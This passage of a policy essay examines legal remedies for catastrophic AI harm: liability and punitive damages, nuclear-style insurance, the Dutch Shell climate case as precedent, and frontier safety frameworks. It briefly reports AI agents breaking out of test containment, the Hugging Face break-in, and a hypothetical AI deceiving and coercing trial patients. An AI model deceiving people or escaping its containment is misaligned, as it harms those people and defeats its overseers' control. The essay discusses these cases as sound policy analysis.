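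### What survives when the victims number in the millions

Remedies have several functions. When a firm's hiring tool has ranked women too low, compensation repairs part of a rejected applicant's loss, and an apology acknowledges that the firm wronged her. The expense deters the firm and its rivals from using biased tools, and retraining the tool prevents it from repeating the error. As the harm grows, some of these functions fail before others.

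| | Millions harmed, courts still working | No one left |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Partial, limited by what the company and the state can pay | None |
| Acknowledgment | Possible through trials, inquiries and apologies | None |
| Deterrence | Partial, because a company cannot lose more than it has | Only from penalties that fall beforehand |
| Preventing recurrence | Possible | Nothing left to protect |

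As a harm grows, repair is the first part of remedy to weaken. If a model helped someone make a virus that killed two million people, and the model's developer could pay $500 billion, bereaved families would get $250,000 for each death, with nothing left for survivors who were disabled. Acknowledging the harm and preventing its recurrence are easier to provide on a large scale. One public inquiry can establish the truth for everyone, and a single order to shut down a model protects everyone it might have harmed next.

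Extinction ends all four functions. The developer's executives would die too, which gives them a personal reason to be careful. But they would bear only a tiny share of the loss, and would keep the profits if nothing went wrong. A legal penalty can influence them only if they expect to pay it before any catastrophe happens.

### Why liability after the event deters too little

This matters for current policy because the Trump administration prefers liability to new AI safety rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks think existing liability law would work better. On 9 October the administration's new AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and to "remedy any and all harm". But US law has not settled whether the developer or the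 user should pay when an AI agent causes harm.

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil examines how tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, could deal with catastrophic AI risk. Weil identifies two weaknesses in the current rules. Victims usually have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, and US courts do not count choosing not to build a system as a reasonable precaution. Weil proposes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts already apply it to some abnormally dangerous activities.

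The other weakness is that even under strict liability, a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company's next model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, which is an expected harm of $10 billion. If the company can pay at most $500 billion, its expected liability is only $0.5 billion, or 5 percent of the expected harm.

Suppose a $1 billion safety measure would halve the risk. It would prevent $5 billion of expected harm but save the company only $0.25 billion in expected liability, so a company interested only in profit would not buy it. The company would also have no financial reason to prefer a $1 trillion disaster to a $10 trillion one, since either would bankrupt it.

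### Weil's proposal for near misses

When a smaller, related harm comes to court, Weil would charge the company for the catastrophe it risked by adding punitive damages to the victim's compensation. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and several fall ill and sue. The company was lucky that the system's misalignment came to light by harming only a few people. If training and deploying the system had carried a one in a million chance of human extinction, Weil would add punitive damages equal to one millionth of the value of everything extinction would destroy. Counting only people alive today, at $10 million each, that would be $80 billion.

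In the earlier example, the company's expected liability is $9.5 billion less than the expected harm. If there is a 5 percent chance that a related near miss will reach court, the extra damages in that case would have to be $9.5 billion ÷ 0.05, or $190 billion, to close that gap. The company's expected liability would then equal the expected harm, and it would have good reason to buy the $1 billion safety measure.

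Weil's formula divides the punitive damages among victims:

*S* = *N* × (*CP* ÷ *CT*) × (*EP* ÷ *EA*)

*S* is one victim's share of the punitive damages, and *N* is the expected harm that no court could make the company pay for. *CP* is that victim's ordinary compensation, and *CT* is the total compensable harm the company could expect its conduct to cause.

The last fraction measures how closely the victim's injury is tied to the catastrophe. *EP* is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 percent. *EA* is the average of this value across all compensable harms. Without this term, a company could save money by suppressing embarrassing small failures without reducing the larger danger.

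The formula gives the same $190 billion if a near miss has a 5 percent chance of happening and would do $100 million of compensable harm. The expected compensable harm, *CT*, is then $5 million, so *CP* ÷ *CT* is 20. But Weil also suggests that juries could estimate *CT* from the harm the system has actually done. That would make *CT* $100 million and the award only $9.5 billion. The company would have a 5 percent chance of paying it, so its expected cost would rise by $475 million. To achieve Weil's aim, juries would have to account for all the times a company takes the same risk and no near miss reaches court.

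### Would a court award $190 billion?

No US court could do this under current law. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on disasters that did not happen. He thinks legislation is the more likely route. A statute could remove the recklessness requirement, but it could not override the constitutional limits the Supreme Court has set. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Court said few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A near miss that did $100 million of damage could therefore justify about $900 million in punitive damages, but Weil's proposal would require $190 billion. In Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), the Court added that a jury may consider potential harm only to the person suing, which would exclude nearly everyone a catastrophe would kill.

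Estimating the risk would be just as difficult. Weil would have evaluators identify particular routes to catastrophe, then estimate whether the system could follow each one and whether it would. The jury would use the estimate a reasonable person would have made when the company trained or deployed the model, because the near miss had not happened by then. But experts disagree enormously about the risk. If the jury accepted a probability of 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 1,000, the expected harm would fall from $10 billion to $1 million.

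Proving causation is another obstacle to remedy. A model's behaviour depends partly on the developer and partly on the user, so each may blame the other. If someone used a model to help make a virus that caused a catastrophe, survivors might be unable to prove which model was used, or that the person would have failed without one.

The proposal also needs someone willing to sue. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) points out that weakened safeguards and breached containment allowed the Hugging Face break-in, and that the gravest scenarios would involve the same kinds of failure. Yet Hugging Face chose not to sue for now. A victim who did sue might still prefer to settle quickly. Someone who lost $100 million might gladly accept $1 billion, and the company would then avoid more than 99 percent of the penalty. A public prosecutor could bring the claim instead, as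 California has done on other legal grounds, but then the penalty would look less like a remedy for the victim.

Weil accepts that his scheme would work poorly if near misses were rare, or if executives expected them to be. In the example, once the chance of a near miss reaching court fell below 1.9 percent, the necessary award would exceed the $500 billion the company could pay. The proposal therefore works better for dangers that give repeated warnings, such as agents breaking out of tests, than for a system that behaves well until it can no longer be stopped.

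### What nuclear law does instead

Nuclear power poses the same problem, and governments have responded by ensuring that some money will be available. American utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The Act sends victims' claims to a single place, requires the operator to carry insurance, and caps total liability. Each reactor owner must also contribute if an accident happens at anyone else's reactor. The combined fund is now about $16 billion, and if damages exceeded that, Congress would have to decide whether to provide more.

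*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that such a cap should get money to victims quickly but does not limit the damage itself. It also draws attention to a rule that would be useful for AI, under which nuclear operators remain liable for harm done by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate. A developer whose poor security let thieves steal a model's weights would be in a similar position.

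Japan chose unlimited liability, but the owner of the Fukushima plant had to carry only ¥120 billion of cover. Compensation for the 2011 disaster has exceeded ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times that amount, and the state had to provide the money to keep the company solvent. In both countries, the public bears the risk of the largest accidents.

Nuclear insurance offers some hope that insurers can price a rare disaster with little data. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, described a 1981 study that inferred an accident rate from insurers' premiums, about one serious accident per 400 years of running a reactor. A government report had estimated one per 20,000. A later review of actual accidents found the insurers' rate more accurate. But insurers cover losses only up to a maximum, which they have not substantially raised since 1957 after adjusting for inflation.

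AI insurers would cover much less than the damage in the example. Trout, who works for one, estimates that commercial insurers could provide a single company with at most about $20 billion, or 0.2 percent of $10 trillion. Actual cover is far smaller. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million. Allen (2026) reports in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that more than 60 insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies. Insurers cannot easily check how a customer uses AI, and one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once.

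Investors could add some money through catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest but lose their value if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) estimates that the first AI bonds might raise $350 million to $500 million, which would be useful after a serious cyberattack but trivial after a global catastrophe.

Compulsory insurance could still make developers safer. Weil compares it with car insurance, because an insurer that has to pay for crashes wants accurate information about what causes them. An AI insurer could demand better containment before covering a developer, which would also reduce the chance of a catastrophe. But premiums would not reflect the worst outcomes, because those would bankrupt the insurer as well as the developer. Weil therefore supports making all frontier developers pay part of the cost when one causes a disaster, as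 nuclear reactor owners must. This would increase the money available for compensation and give each company a reason to care about its rivals' safety.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) would apply a nuclear-style regime both to events that caused catastrophic losses and to events that "easily could have caused" them. For the risks no insurer could cover, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) proposes that the government charge each developer a fee based on experts' estimates of the danger. In the example, the fee would be about $9.5 billion. The fee has clear advantages over punitive damages, because the company would pay before anything went wrong and nobody would have to sue. But it would still depend on the disputed probability, and paying it to the treasury would not compensate anyone.

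Nuclear law limits what victims can claim, but in return it gives them a guaranteed fund and generally does not require them to prove that the operator was careless. A bill that OpenAI supported in Illinois in April 2026 would have been worse for victims. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes Wired's report that the bill would shield developers from liability for harms such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, unless they had acted intentionally or recklessly. Someone injured by a developer who was careless but not reckless could therefore have lost her claim because the disaster was large.

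Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave right-holders worse off if it raises the cost of insuring against injury by more than the added safety is worth. This is a good reason to be careful about imposing strict liability for ordinary AI accidents, but a weaker one for catastrophic risks, because almost nobody has insurance against them.

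### Remedies that act beforehand

If a remedy must reach people while they are alive, it may have to come before the harm. The clearest example is an injunction, which judges sometimes use to control future risks, as when a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its emissions. But in Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council (2008), the US Supreme Court held that anyone seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is *likely*, not just possible. Extinction would be irreparable, but if its probability is 1 in 1,000, it is not likely in the ordinary sense.

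A claimant would do better to rely on an incident that has already happened. If an AI agent has broken into a hospital's records, a patient could ask a court to order better containment to prevent another breach. She would not have to prove a risk of extinction, though the order might also reduce it.

People can complain to the OECD's National Contact Points, the government offices that mediate disputes about companies' conduct, before anyone has been injured. Because the OECD Guidelines cover potential harms, a campaign group could complain that a developer had failed to assess catastrophic risks properly. Mediation might lead the developer to promise to publish test results or admit outside inspectors. The developer can refuse to take part, so the process is most useful against a company that cares about its reputation. It is also too slow to stop a release planned for next month.

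A company's own complaints channel could be faster. Under the commentary on Principle 29, it should be open to people who believe they "will be" harmed, even if they do not allege a human rights abuse. Applied literally to extinction, this would include everyone on Earth. A developer cannot talk to eight billion people, but it could answer representative complaints in public. However, it would be judging objections to its own most profitable decisions.

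Staff often know about a danger before anyone outside the company does, as the OpenAI team did when it noticed the agents' activity in May. A useful channel would take warnings directly to someone with the authority to halt a test, and to a regulator if the company did nothing. The United Nations commentary lists fear of reprisal among the barriers that keep people from complaining, so employees would need protection from dismissal. They would also need permission to give the regulator confidential information, since a warning without evidence would be easy to ignore.

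Incident reporting gets information out of the company even when no employee speaks up. California, New York and Illinois now require it for frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). When victims have not noticed the harm, a report can be the first step towards an ordinary remedy, but a report to a government office does not help them unless someone passes the information on to them.

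Learning from incidents can conflict with compensating victims. Allen recommends that Congress protect mandatory reports of severe incidents from disclosure in lawsuits and freedom of information requests. That would encourage honest reporting, but a patient suing over a failure would lose what might be her best evidence. A fair compromise would keep the company's analysis of its mistakes confidential but require it to tell the people affected what happened and to preserve the logs for a court.

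### Whose remedy is it?

The United Nations list of remedies includes injunctions and guarantees of non-repetition, which gives some support to counting prevention as remedy. But in the same passage, the purpose of remedies is to "counteract or make good any human rights harms that have occurred", and Principle 25 is about abuses that occur. A patient who obtains a guarantee of non-repetition after an AI agent has copied her records receives a remedy in this sense. It would stretch the term to include an order won by someone the developer has not yet harmed.

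Whether a measure is a remedy should also depend on who controls it. The person with the complaint should be able to start the process, see the important evidence and get a decision that binds the company. An injunction gives her all of this if she can meet the legal test. A complaint to a National Contact Point gives her a hearing but no binding decision. Incident reporting, compulsory insurance and government fees give her no part in the process, so they are safety regulation rather than remedies, although a state may need them to fulfil its duty to protect life.

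Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that US senators were considering a draft bill in September 2026 that would give companies a duty of care and let the federal government stop a model's release. The power to stop a release could protect people from extinction far better than any lawsuit after the event. But if officials decided not to use it, a person exposed to the risk would have no remedy against the developer.

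Legislators could let members of the public petition the regulator to block a model, require the regulator to answer with reasons, and allow a court to review the answer. To handle thousands of identical petitions, or petitions a company files to delay a competitor, the regulator could combine duplicates and reject those without evidence. The court could check whether the regulator had examined the evidence and followed its own rules, without deciding how likely extinction was. Judges are more familiar with this kind of review and can finish it before the model's release.

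## What happened when these norms were applied to climate change?

Campaigners have already used the UN Guiding Principles in court against climate change, a danger that is global and mostly still to come. In 2021 a Dutch court relied on the principles when it ordered the oil company Shell to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 45 percent. An appeal court cancelled the order in 2024 but kept much of the reasoning, and the Dutch Supreme Court had not ruled by early December 2026. The case is the closest precedent for a claim about catastrophic AI risk, and its failed arguments could be as useful to an AI claimant as its successful ones.

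### How a Dutch court arrived at 45 percent

Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, sued Royal Dutch Shell in 2019, together with six other organisations and more than 17,000 individuals. They asked the court to order Shell to cut its emissions by 2030, not to award compensation.

No Dutch statute set such a limit for a single company. But under Article 6:162 of the Dutch Civil Code, a company acts unlawfully if it breaches the unwritten rules of proper social conduct, and judges have to work out what this duty of care requires in each case. In its judgment of 26 May 2021, which the campaign group Milieudefensie published as *Verdict Climatecase Shell*, the Hague District Court listed 14 considerations that it took into account.

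The claimants could not invoke the right to life directly against Shell, because that right applies between states and citizens. The judges instead considered the values behind it when they interpreted Shell's duty of care. They then used the UN Guiding Principles as a guideline for what a company should do. Because the principles had such wide international support, the judges thought it irrelevant whether Shell had committed itself to them, though Shell stated on its website that it had.

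The principles also affected which emissions counted. About 85 percent of Shell's emissions were indirect, largely from customers burning its fuel. The court counted end users among the business relationships that Principle 13 covers. It therefore required Shell to achieve the cut in its own operations, but only to make a serious effort to achieve it among suppliers and customers. That effort might mean giving up new investments in oil and gas.

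The 45 percent figure came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. The IPCC had found that cutting global emissions by a net 45 percent between 2010 and 2030 would give a 50 percent chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and an 85 percent chance of limiting it to 2°C. The judges accepted that these global pathways did not set out what any one company should do, but they still used a net 45 percent cut from 2019 levels as the guideline for Shell, because Shell was a major emitter and had to do its part.

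Shell objected that competitors would sell whatever oil it did not. The court doubted that they would replace all of it, citing research suggesting that for every 100 barrels left undeveloped in one region, the world eventually burns 20 to 60 fewer. The court also ordered Shell to comply while any appeal was pending.

The judges allowed the campaigners to bring the claim on behalf of current and future residents of the Netherlands. They rejected it on behalf of the world's population because warming will affect people in different places at very different times and in different ways.

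### What the appeal court kept and what it rejected

The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) cancelled the order against Shell on 12 November 2024, but it had no doubt that protection from dangerous climate change is a human right. Like the lower court, it used the UN Guiding Principles and the OECD Guidelines to interpret the duty of care. It held that a company's duty depends on factors such as the severity of the danger and the company's contribution to it and capacity to combat it. The court found that Shell had a greater duty than most companies because it had been a major seller of fossil fuels for over a century. It also held that obeying existing climate laws was not enough, because legislators had not meant those laws to be exhaustive.

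The judges added that Shell's planned investments in new oil and gas fields might conflict with its duty, since companies that develop new fields have a reason to keep using them for decades. They did not rule on this because the claimants had asked only for a percentage cut in emissions.

The claim about emissions from Shell's own operations failed because a court can order a company to prevent a breach only if a breach is likely. Shell already planned to cut these emissions by 50 percent from their 2016 level by 2030, slightly more than the claimants wanted. By the end of 2023 it had cut them by 31 percent.

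The court could not find a percentage cut in customers' emissions that applied to Shell. The 45 percent figure is an average across all countries and sectors. If Shell sold gas to a power station that had been burning another company's coal, Shell's reported emissions would rise while the world's fell. The court looked for a figure specific to oil and gas, but the experts' estimates of the necessary cut ranged from 28.5 to 51.7 percent for oil alone. The International Energy Agency had changed its figure for oil from 35 to 28 percent in two years.

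The claimants could not use the precautionary principle to establish which standard Shell had to meet. The Hague Court of Appeal explained that the principle deals with uncertainty about the consequences of an activity, and nobody doubted the consequences of emitting carbon dioxide. The uncertainty was about the standard itself, and the judges thought precaution could not justify resolving it against a private company.

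The court also found that the order might achieve nothing. About two thirds of the customer emissions Shell reported came from oil and gas that other companies had produced and Shell resold. Shell could meet its target by giving up some of that trade, and other traders would take it over. Shell's expert pointed out that when the energy trader Enron went bankrupt in 2001, the effect on the oil market lasted only a few months. The court accepted that producing less oil might reduce emissions, but found that the claimants had not shown that reselling less would.

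### The case in the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court heard both sides on 22 May 2026. Roger Cox, one of the campaigners' lawyers, argued that the appeal judges had used a broad range of sources to decide that Shell had a duty, but had looked only for scientific consensus to decide what the duty required. He called these questions "two sides of the same normative coin" (Milieudefensie, 2026). The campaigners' *Notes of the Oral Arguments* (Fruytier and Cox, 2026) argue that the same sources should answer both.

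This is a strong argument, because judges regularly decide what care requires without a scientific consensus. A court can find that a driver was going too fast in fog even if experts disagree about the safest speed. But it usually makes that finding about one driver on one road, after hearing from everyone involved. Three lawyers at the Dutch firm De Brauw see a target for Shell differently. They write in *Climate Change Regulation 2026* that choosing a climate scenario as a legal standard is "a policy choice", because scenarios describe what could happen under particular assumptions about technology and policy (Roessingh, Hinse and van der Rijt, 2026). Shell also maintains that a binding target would be ineffective and counter-productive (Alliance News, *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court*, 2026).

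The Supreme Court will decide whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly and explained their findings adequately. It will not consider new evidence. Insurance Journal (2026) gave early 2027 as the expected date of a decision. Roessingh and colleagues expected the court's independent adviser, the Advocate General, to give an opinion by the end of March 2027 and the judges to rule between April and September.

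After its defeat, Milieudefensie brought a second case in May 2026, asking a court in Amsterdam to stop Shell from producing oil and gas in fields it had decided to develop after 1 January 2022. This claim builds on the appeal court's remark about new fields. It also avoids the problem of the missing percentage, because a judge can decide whether Shell should exploit a particular field without calculating Shell's fair share of a global cut.

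### Other climate rulings

In *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had violated the rights of older women by doing too little about climate change. Four individual applicants did not qualify as victims because they had not shown that climate change affected them intensely enough to create a pressing need for individual protection. But the Court let their association sue, even though its members might not have qualified individually. It based this exception on special features of climate change, including the burden on future generations. Less than a year later, it did not let associations sue in the Campania waste case. The
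features it cited for climate change also fit AI catastrophe fairly well, but a court would have to agree to extend the exception.

A German court dealt with probability more directly. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, feared that a melting glacier would flood his house. He sued the German power company RWE for about 0.5 percent of the cost of flood protection, matching RWE's share of historical emissions. In 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm held that a large emitter could in principle be liable for climate harm abroad. But it dismissed his claim because it put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at only about 1 percent. Someone who feared a 1 percent chance of human extinction within 30 years could argue that a lower probability should be enough for such a grave harm, but the ruling sets no lower threshold she could rely on.

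Two international courts gave advisory opinions in 2025, mainly about states' obligations. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, in Advisory Opinion 32/25, expected states to regulate companies' emissions and to require human rights due diligence on climate. A narrow majority also declared that international law absolutely prohibits conduct that could irreversibly damage the ecosystem on which life depends. That wording might not cover an AI system that killed all humans but left the ecosystem intact. The International Court of Justice called climate change an "existential problem of planetary proportions" and found that a state can breach international law by failing to regulate private emitters. Neither opinion binds companies, but a national judge could cite both when deciding what a careful company would do.

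National courts disagree about whether judges should take this role. In May 2026, Germany's highest civil court rejected climate claims against BMW and Mercedes-Benz. Roessingh and colleagues describe this as the first final judgment by a European country's top civil court on whether private law obliges companies to cut emissions. A month later, a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions its customers produce when they burn its oil and gas, as Sarliève (2026) described in *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*

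### From a voluntary norm to a legal duty

The Dutch judges did not treat the UN Guiding Principles as law. They treated them as evidence of what society expects from a careful company, in roughly these steps:

1. National law contains an open rule, such as a duty to take proper care.
2. A danger threatens interests that human rights law protects.
3. A widely endorsed norm describes what companies should do about such dangers.
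4. The judge uses the norm to interpret the open rule, so a company that ignores it may be acting unlawfully.
5. Technical evidence, and the company's own role and abilities, determine how much it must do.

Ruggie's account of corporate responsibility refers to social expectations. In a country whose private law also refers to them, a judge can turn that responsibility into a legal duty. A claimant can then sue the company itself, which she cannot do before the European Court of Human Rights.

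Non-binding agreements matter more in practice than they seem to. The Paris Agreement does not bind Shell, but the 2021 court relied on its temperature goals. If governments agreed on non-binding red lines for AI, a Dutch judge could use them similarly. Companies might respond by making fewer promises. The appeal court noted that Shell had endorsed the UN Guiding Principles, and took Shell's own targets for customer emissions as evidence that it could influence those emissions. On the 2021 court's reasoning, though, a developer would gain little by refusing to endorse the principles.

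### How similar are the two dangers?

| | Climate change | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A company's contribution | Tonnes of carbon dioxide, which companies report | A chance of harm that no one can measure |
| How the harm happens | Settled science | Disputed |
| Harm so far | About 1.2°C of warming | Break-ins and other incidents, but no catastrophe |
| Agreed limit | 1.5 to 2°C, with a matching carbon budget | None |
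| Contributors | Billions of fuel users and many companies | A handful of frontier developers |

Most of these differences favour the climate claimant. Every tonne of carbon dioxide adds to warming, so Shell could not claim that its emissions made no difference. A single AI training run may add nothing to the danger, or it may produce the one model that causes the catastrophe. A claimant who cannot tell which would have to argue that creating the risk of catastrophe is itself careless.

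AI has no equivalent of the carbon budget, the amount the world can still emit before it passes a given temperature, but this matters less than it seems. In 2021 the Hague court found that the carbon budget would run out within 12 years if emissions stayed the same. The claimants still lost on appeal, partly because nobody could say what Shell's share of the necessary cut was. An AI budget would be even harder to use. Suppose governments decided that the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe must stay below one in a million, and divided that risk equally among five developers. Each would be allowed one in five million, and no test could show whether it had stayed within its share. A red line would work better because it applies in full to every developer.

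The main advantage for a claimant against an AI developer is that there are few developers. Shell can point to the millions of drivers who decide how much petrol to burn, but a developer whose agents break out of a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, has nobody comparable to point to. Such an escape resembles the emissions from Shell's own operations, for which the court in 2021 required Shell to achieve a result. Misuse by customers is closer to the emissions from the fuel Shell sells, for which the court required a serious effort.

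The small number of frontier AI developers also weakens the argument that if one company stops, another will do the same thing instead. Another trader can quickly take over Shell's resale business, but very few companies can train a frontier model, even if some rivals are only months behind.

### What an AI claimant would have to prove

A Dutch campaign group that sued a frontier AI developer under the same duty of care would first have to prove that the danger was real. Milieudefensie hardly needed to do this because Shell accepted that climate change was dangerous. An AI developer could call experts who consider extinction implausible, though any public warnings from its own chief executive would count against it.

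The group might have a stronger claim under an older part of Dutch law. In 1965 the Supreme Court decided the case of a café customer who fell through a cellar hatch that a Coca-Cola deliveryman had left open. Judges have since assessed dangerous situations by asking how likely people are to be inattentive, how likely an accident is, how serious the consequences could be and how burdensome precautions would be. The Hague appeal judges did not use this test, because they thought climate change differed from the hazards it was made for. A poorly sealed test environment is much more like an open hatch. The claimants could use the July break-ins as evidence of carelessness and of the likelihood of an accident, and better containment costs far less than giving up oil production.

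Standing might be easier to establish in a case about AI extinction risk than it was in the Shell case. In 2021, the court refused to let campaigners represent everyone in the world because warming affects people so differently. That reason would not apply to extinction, which would affect everyone in the same way. Even so, a cautious group would claim only for Dutch residents.

The group would then need a specific standard. If it asked the court to order the developer to cut its catastrophic risk by 45 percent, it would lose for the same reason Milieudefensie did, and appealing to precaution would not help. It should instead ask for conduct that a judge can describe and an inspector can check, such as independent testing before release or a ban on running agents that the developer cannot shut down. It would need evidence that careful developers already take such measures or that experts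 widely recommend them.

A claimant would also have to show that the developer was likely to breach the standard. A developer with a detailed safety plan and a record of following it could defeat the claim, as Shell did over emissions from its own operations. Repeated AI escapes, or a promised safeguard that the company quietly dropped, would be good evidence against the developer.

Even then, the order would have to make Dutch residents safer. If the developer could comply by moving its riskiest training to a partner abroad, a court might find the order as pointless as stopping Shell from reselling other companies' oil. The group should therefore ask for an order that also covers the developer's partners.

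Most frontier AI developers are American, so a Dutch court might not have jurisdiction. Shell moved its headquarters to London in 2022, and in its second case against the company, Milieudefensie argues that it can still sue in the Netherlands because the damage occurs there. According to Roessingh and colleagues, accepting this argument would let campaigners sue any company in the world in Dutch courts over its contribution to climate change. Someone suing an AI developer could try the same argument, but would be relying on damage that had not yet happened.

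The Shell case will have taken about eight years by the time the Supreme Court rules, and a frontier developer can release many models in that time. Dutch judges can issue interim orders within weeks in urgent cases, but they are reluctant to do so when the facts are complex and disputed, as they would be in a case about AI catastrophe.

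## What do frontier safety frameworks and laws rest on?

A Dutch judge deciding how much care an AI developer owes would want to know what careful developers already do. Much of the evidence would come from frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which developers name dangerous capabilities and state what they will do when a model reaches them. A few recent laws require such policies. Neither the frameworks nor most of the laws grew out of human rights. Four questions help identify their basis: what triggers a company's duty, to whom the company owes it, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach.

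### From Seoul to the current frameworks

In May 2024, at a summit that South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework with thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below those thresholds. Anthropic had published a policy of this kind in September 2023 and OpenAI that December, so the summit mainly turned two companies' practice into an expectation for the industry.

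The signatories did not settle whose judgment decides whether a risk is intolerable. Each company set its own thresholds, though the signatories agreed that outsiders, including their home governments, could contribute to them. They also gave nobody a right to enforce the promises, so a company that broke them would lose little except its reputation.

A framework consists of if-then rules. For example, if tests show that a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, the company must have certain safeguards in place before releasing it. Such rules avoid a problem with ranking harms by likelihood, because a company can test whether a model has this ability without knowing the probability of a pandemic.

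The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. It tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Severity and irremediability also appear in the UN Guiding Principles, and the plausibility condition is the credibility test that Principle 24 lacks. But OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it involves thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, whereas the torture of one person is severe under the UN Guiding Principles.

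Astra, the model whose strongest cyber abilities OpenAI limited to trusted testers in September 2026, was the first to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can use the right tools to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already decided to rewrite the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, but the finding still triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards. That requirement had real effects, since OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to computing costs.

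The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) set "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. It also covered models whose reasoning could help them undermine human control.

Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy "a voluntary framework for addressing catastrophic risks". The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and was the third in ten weeks. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to hold back any model whose safeguards were not ready, partly because a company that stops alone may let less careful rivals take the lead. OpenAI's framework similarly allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. This is a realistic view of competition, but it does not fit the UN Guiding Principles,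 under which a company's responsibility does not shrink because someone else behaves worse.

Anthropic also publishes regular risk reports. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, explains changes to two thresholds, for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. It describes the risk from misalignment in words rather than numbers, so readers can't tell how much risk Anthropic has accepted on everyone's behalf. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that severe misalignment pervades a model's behaviour without anyone noticing, and "somewhat likely" that the company would prevent such misalignment from causing a catastrophe. If those phrases mean 2 percent and 60 percent, the remaining chance of catastrophe is 0.8 percent. If they mean 0.1 percent and 80 percent, it is 0.02 percent, which is 40 times lower.

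Most of the checking happens inside the companies. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for defeating its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* recorded the goal as complete in October, three months early. The company chose the goal, ran the comparison and announced the result itself, though it has a policy that lets staff report breaches and protects them from retaliation. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its internal checkers, the preparedness team, in July, but OpenAI replied that the team remained (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*).

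### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of what these documents commit companies to do. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management, published it in December 2025. The study scores 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and gives supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

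Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 percent, the score a company would get if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Dimension | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
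| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

The gap is widest for governance, which covers who decides, who can object and who audits. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit. Companies could close much of the gap by copying one another, without any scientific advance. Even the best scores for risk analysis were low, which is more worrying because no company had a good method to copy.

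Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues think a developer should express this as a probability and a severity, then show that its thresholds and safeguards keep the risk below that level. Most developers instead referred to "severe" or "acceptable" risks. Without a stated limit, outsiders cannot see the basis for a company's if-then rules, such as why it chose a model passing a virology test as the point at which to act.

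Most frameworks also scored near zero on searching for unknown dangers. Mitigations for loss of control were mostly research plans. Human rights due diligence at least starts with a broader search, because it covers every recognised right.

The scores measure what companies wrote, so a careful company with a vague document could score lower than a careless one with a well-drafted document. The benchmark also came from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors. Readers who doubt that nuclear power is the right model for AI will learn more from the individual findings than from the totals. Several frameworks, including Anthropic's, have changed since the study, so the ranking may be out of date.

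### Europe's code and the place of fundamental rights

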